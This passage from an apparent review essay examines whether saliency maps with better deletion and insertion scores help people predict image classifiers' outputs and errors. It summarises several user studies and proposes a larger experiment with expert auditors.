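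Müller also found that the outcome depended heavily on the comparison. People may do better with a map than with no explanation, but no better than with similar training images, as in the ImageNet experiment. The choice of attribution method and other properties of the explanations had surprisingly little influence. Evidence on which images maps help with most, and which people they help most, was limited, so an auditor can't learn from the review whether expertise makes maps more useful. Müller did not exclude studies for small samples or weak statistics, and how often a result appears in the review is only a rough guide to how likely it is.

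For the third audit task, finding a systematic flaw, the best evidence still comes from experiments with planted flaws, in which people rarely recognized a cue they hadn't been told to look for. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants had an easier job than auditors in one respect, because the researchers had already chosen 12 relevant examples for each forecast. An auditor has to choose which maps to look at, and Alqaraawi and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that explored how to make that choice.

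## Do maps with better scores help people more?

If the four steps held, people who learned from maps with better deletion and insertion scores would predict a model's outputs more accurately. Researchers can measure this link directly, without knowing which step fails if the link is missing. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured it for six attribution methods and three pairs of classes.

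The researchers collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and an attention check. Each person worked on one pair of classes in one of eight groups, with about 30 people per group for each pair. In a training phase, everyone saw five photographs with the classifier's output for each. Six groups also saw saliency maps, with a different method for each group. A seventh saw model-blind maps, which mark whatever catches the eye, and the eighth saw no maps. Everyone then predicted the classifier's outputs for seven new photographs, without maps. They repeated this cycle until they had done it three times, for a total of 15 training photographs.

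Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test because a map can reveal the model's output. Hiding them also put participants in the position of an auditor predicting what a model will do.

The measure of success is Utility. If $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who has trained on $K$ photographs with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is one who has trained on the same photographs without them, then

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

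where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new photograph $x$. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of these ratios for 5, 10 and 15 photographs. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

The first task repeated the husky and wolf problem, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by outline. For the third task, on failures, Colin and colleagues chose kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet50 often confused. A dagger in the table marks a significant improvement over no maps.

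| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Model-blind | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf result favors maps. People who trained with Grad-CAM predicted 82.5% of the outputs correctly on average, while people who trained without maps predicted 61.6%. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so even if the Grad-CAM group was right about every correct output, it must have foreseen about 65% of the errors. Greater suspicion of the classifier can't explain the Grad-CAM group's score, since someone who expected an error every time would score only 50%.

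No method helped on the fox task. The eight groups did not differ significantly (F(7,233) = 1.26, p > .05), and the Grad-CAM group averaged 53.7%, below the 59.9% of people without maps. Half of the outputs were wrong, as in the husky and wolf task, so the error rate does not explain why the maps didn't help here. The fox errors had no simple explanation like the visible background cue that led to the husky and wolf errors.

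### Utility and the deletion score

Colin and colleagues plotted each method's Utility against its faithfulness, measured as 1 minus the deletion score so that higher is better. They describe the relation as weak and perhaps negative. The least useful methods for huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity predicted Utility no better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes μFidelity as the correlation between the importance of features and the fall in the model's score when a fill replaces them. Colin and colleagues conclude that too much focus on faithfulness seems to come at the expense of usefulness.

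There are too few data to support that conclusion. With six methods, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and the paper's text gives no coefficient. The fox task adds little evidence because none of the maps worked. On the leaves, five of the six methods led to average accuracies within 2.4 percentage points of one another, which is hardly more than sampling error for groups of 30. The comparison therefore depends mainly on six data points from the husky and wolf task. A strong positive relation would probably have shown up even in so few points, so the result is still a reason not to choose a method by its deletion score alone.

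The choice of fill may also have biased the comparison. Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that removal tests favour methods that use the same fill internally, but they don't say which fill they used. Gradient-Input had the lowest Utility on the leaves and tied for the lowest on huskies and wolves. It is also one of the methods that get the best possible deletion score on a linear model with a black fill. If the test used black, part of the negative trend may come from that advantage.

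Even with a precise correlation across methods, an auditor could not tell whether a better-scoring map of the same photograph helps people more, because the methods differ in much more than their scores. Grad-CAM, for example, draws smooth patches, while Gradient-Input draws fine speckle. People might learn more from the better-scoring maps within each method, but the correlation across methods would still be negative if the smoother method scored worse on average and was easier to read.

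The participants were lay people who chose between two classes after seeing at most 15 examples. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

### Where to look, but not what to look for

Colin and colleagues looked for another explanation of why all the methods failed on the foxes. They first tried the maps' complexity, which they estimated by how well each map compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on one task, but complexity did not explain the failure on the foxes.

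They then tested whether the highlighted parts of the two classes looked too much alike for people to learn anything from their location. They cut patches from the most important regions of each class and compared them with LPIPS, a neural-network measure that approximates how different two images look to people. They report 1 minus LPIPS, so higher values mean greater similarity. The fox patches scored 0.378 to 0.41, and the husky and wolf patches scored 0.241 to 0.309.

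Across all 18 combinations of method and task, the published similarity and Utility values correlate at about −0.75. Much of this correlation comes from differences between the tasks, which also used different networks and kinds of image. Within tasks, the correlation is −0.97 for the huskies and wolves, −0.62 for the leaves, and −0.31 for the foxes. The correlation for the leaves disappears when Gradient-Input is excluded.

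Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above some threshold of similarity. Integrated Gradients is an exception in their own figures. It scored 0.411 on the leaves, as high as any method scored on the foxes, but still significantly improved people's predictions on the leaves. The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier example of two classifiers that use different properties of a wolf's fur, but three tasks are not enough to establish it.

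### Maps that differ only in correctness

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* separates the effect of a heatmap's score from the effect of its style. Its simulated AI classifies a series of 200 time points by whether a stretch of 30 points contains a peak or a valley. The rest of the series has peaks and valleys of similar size, so people need the heatmap to find the right stretch. The researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways until it covered only part of that stretch, without changing its colours, smoothness or noise. They divided the 200 participants among four levels of overlap.

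The study measured overlap, not a deletion score, but a simple model shows how the two could be related. Suppose that the 30 points contribute equally to an output of 1, and that a test removes the highlighted points first, in random order, and then the others, also in random order. The expected deletion score is then

$$0.075 + 0.5\,(1 - \text{overlap})$$

and a random ranking of all the points would score 0.5. The last column of the table gives the results of this formula, and the other columns give the study's findings.

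| Overlap | People's accuracy | People who named the rule | Deletion score in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 0.075 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 0.150 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 0.225 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 0.300 |

People with fully correct maps did significantly better than people whose maps had 70% or 55% overlap, but equal steps in the deletion score did not bring equal gains in accuracy. The result for the step from 85% to 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a slight loss to a gain of almost 15 points. For the step from 55% to 70%, the researchers could rule out a gain of 10 points or more.

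In the simple model, a map with 70% overlap scores 0.225, which is far better than a random ranking. But people who saw such maps had an accuracy close to the 50% they would get by guessing, so the maps were almost useless to them.

The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so the poor maps may have misled people or just not informed them. The simulated AI was always right, so nobody had to predict an error.

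### Correct maps that people could not use

Only 23 of the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly. Of those 23, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. An auditor who has to write down a flaw for someone else to fix would need to describe the rule as well as predict the outputs.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) found something similar among people with machine learning experience. In one task, participants decided which of two bus and train detectors was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One detector had learned from wrong labels and responded to cars. In the other task, participants predicted whether a detector's output would change after part of the photograph was blurred. Some saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM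 maps, and others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules to reveal the answer.

Even the oracle maps did not significantly improve people's accuracy. When people had them throughout, they were right 75.6% of the time on the first task, compared with 67.8% without maps. On the second task, they were right 68.1% of the time with maps and 56.9% without. The margins of error were about 9 to 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

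The written answers suggest that maps can draw people's attention to some model behaviors and away from others. With the oracle maps, 41.7% of people mentioned that one detector responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without maps. In the blurring task, 83.3% of people without maps noticed that the output rarely changed when the detector had found no bus or train, compared with 12.5% of people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

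### Studies of a different link

Several other studies measure something else, though they seem to answer the same question. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, compared people's accuracy with how well maps located the object, not with deletion or insertion scores. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* nevertheless cites their study as finding no relationship between human performance and "functional metrics", a term that usually includes deletion.

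Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, ran what amounts to an insertion test on people. They showed 62 people partly masked photographs of happy and angry faces and asked which emotion they saw. Between 5% and 60% of the pixels were visible, chosen in the order set by a saliency map. People recognized emotions best with Guided Backprop and worst with plain gradients. When the researchers gave the masked photographs to the classifier, there was no clear ranking of the methods by its accuracy.

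The participants named the emotion rather than predicting the classifier's output. Guided Backprop may have done best because its maps preserve the visible outline of a face, even though they depend little on what the network has learned. The classifier was also poor. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), a longer version of the study, reports that it was right on about 59% of 114 faces. Always answering "happiness" would have been right on 61%. The accuracy of such a classifier is weak evidence of which pixels matter to it.

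For text, *ICE* (2026) correlates a map's faithfulness with its plausibility, measured as overlap with the words that people marked as evidence. For three language models and two attribution methods, the correlations were between −0.018 and 0.033, each based on at least 351 examples. This is fairly precise evidence that faithfulness and plausibility can be unrelated, but nobody in the comparison predicted a model's output.

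*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop in a study with 166 people, using people's ratings, their task performance, and mathematical metrics. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that the three kinds of evaluation did not agree on the best method. Müller likewise says that automated metrics typically diverge from user studies. But Kares and colleagues compared only three methods, so disagreement about the best one is weak evidence about how closely a map's metric scores relate to how much it helps people.

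### The tests as a necessary check

A defender of deletion and insertion tests can accept all this and still claim that a bad score shows a map won't help an auditor, even though a good score doesn't show that it will. The auditor would then use the tests only to discard maps. This argument works only if people can't learn a model's cue from a map that puts it in the wrong place, and if such a map will do badly on the tests.

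The experiment with shifted heatmaps supports the first premise, since almost no one found the rule once the overlap fell to 70%. Colin and colleagues' model-blind maps also did not clearly help people on any task. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical map of random words and punctuation is useful without being faithful, but only to someone who already has the map of the new input.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from artificial settings. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested attribution methods on a synthetic task in which the relevant pixels were known. Insertion and deletion tests ranked the methods in nearly the same order as a direct comparison with those pixels. This shows that the tests can work when the fill causes no problems.

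The premise is less certain on real images. Plain gradient maps did worse than a random order on one of Samek and colleagues' datasets, and no better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Yet they tied with SmoothGrad as the most useful maps on the leaves. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks and images. But an auditor who rejected gradient maps because of published benchmarks could have missed one of the two most helpful methods for the leaf task.

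There is therefore stronger evidence that a map must be faithful to help with forecasting than that it must score well on deletion or insertion tests. None of these experiments showed people passing and failing maps that looked alike. A clear failure under several fills is still a reason to distrust a map, but there is no comparable support for using a stricter cut-off to rank the remaining maps.

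### A study that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would have to change a map's score without changing how the map looks. Researchers could do this by using the same maps for two models. They could train one wolf classifier that relies on the snow and another that relies on the animal, then choose training photographs on which both give the same outputs, such as wolves on snow and huskies on grass. One group of auditors would see maps that mark the background, and another would see maps that mark the animal. Each set of maps would be faithful to one classifier and unfaithful to the other.

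Both groups would then predict outputs for new photographs on which the classifiers disagree, such as huskies on snow. Let $a$ be the share of predictions that follow the background in the group with background maps, and $b$ the share in the group with animal maps. Averaged over the two classifiers, accuracy is

$$\text{faithful maps: } \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}, \qquad \text{unfaithful maps: } \frac{(1 - a) + b}{2}$$

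The benefit of a faithful map is $a - b$. Auditors with model-blind maps or no maps would average exactly one half, because nothing they see distinguishes the two classifiers. Maps that mark part of the snow and part of the animal would give the scores in between.

A second part should use maps from real attribution methods and ordinary training photographs, including some that the model gets wrong. The score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so researchers can redraw every map with the same set of values without changing its score. Smoothness can affect the score, so they would average all the maps over the same grid before running the tests. They would run the tests with black, grey, blurred and interpolated fills, and count one map as better than another only if it scores better with all four.

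The researchers should plant failures that the auditors don't know about. The cues that cause these failures could include a hospital tag, a property such as fur colour, and a cue spread over the whole picture, with several networks for each. The researchers would use Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score to confirm that a network relies on its cue. Some networks should have no planted flaw, so that the researchers can measure false alarms.

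The participants should be people who inspect models for work, including specialists such as radiologists when the images require them. A language model would be a poor substitute because it can bypass the explanations, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns.

For each new test image, the auditors would estimate the probability that the network is wrong, without seeing a map or the network's output. Probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no answers produced some of the null results in this field because they are open to lucky guesses. The analysis should report results separately for images the network gets wrong and images it gets right. A group that sees only the training outputs and confidence scores would show whether maps add anything to information that is easier to obtain.

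Such a study would have to be large. The time series experiment was planned with 50 people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point difference. By the same calculation, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 150 people per group, or nearly 280 if accuracy varied as much as it did among people with fully correct heatmaps. Expert auditors are scarce, so each would need to assess several networks with maps of different quality.

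If auditors predicted the model's errors steadily better as the score rose, across the range of scores that real methods get, developers would have good reason to choose maps by deletion and insertion. If predictions improved only between maps that fail the tests and maps that pass, that would support using the tests to filter out bad maps. If auditors did better with maps than without, but no better with higher-scoring maps, the scores would be measuring something that auditors don't need.
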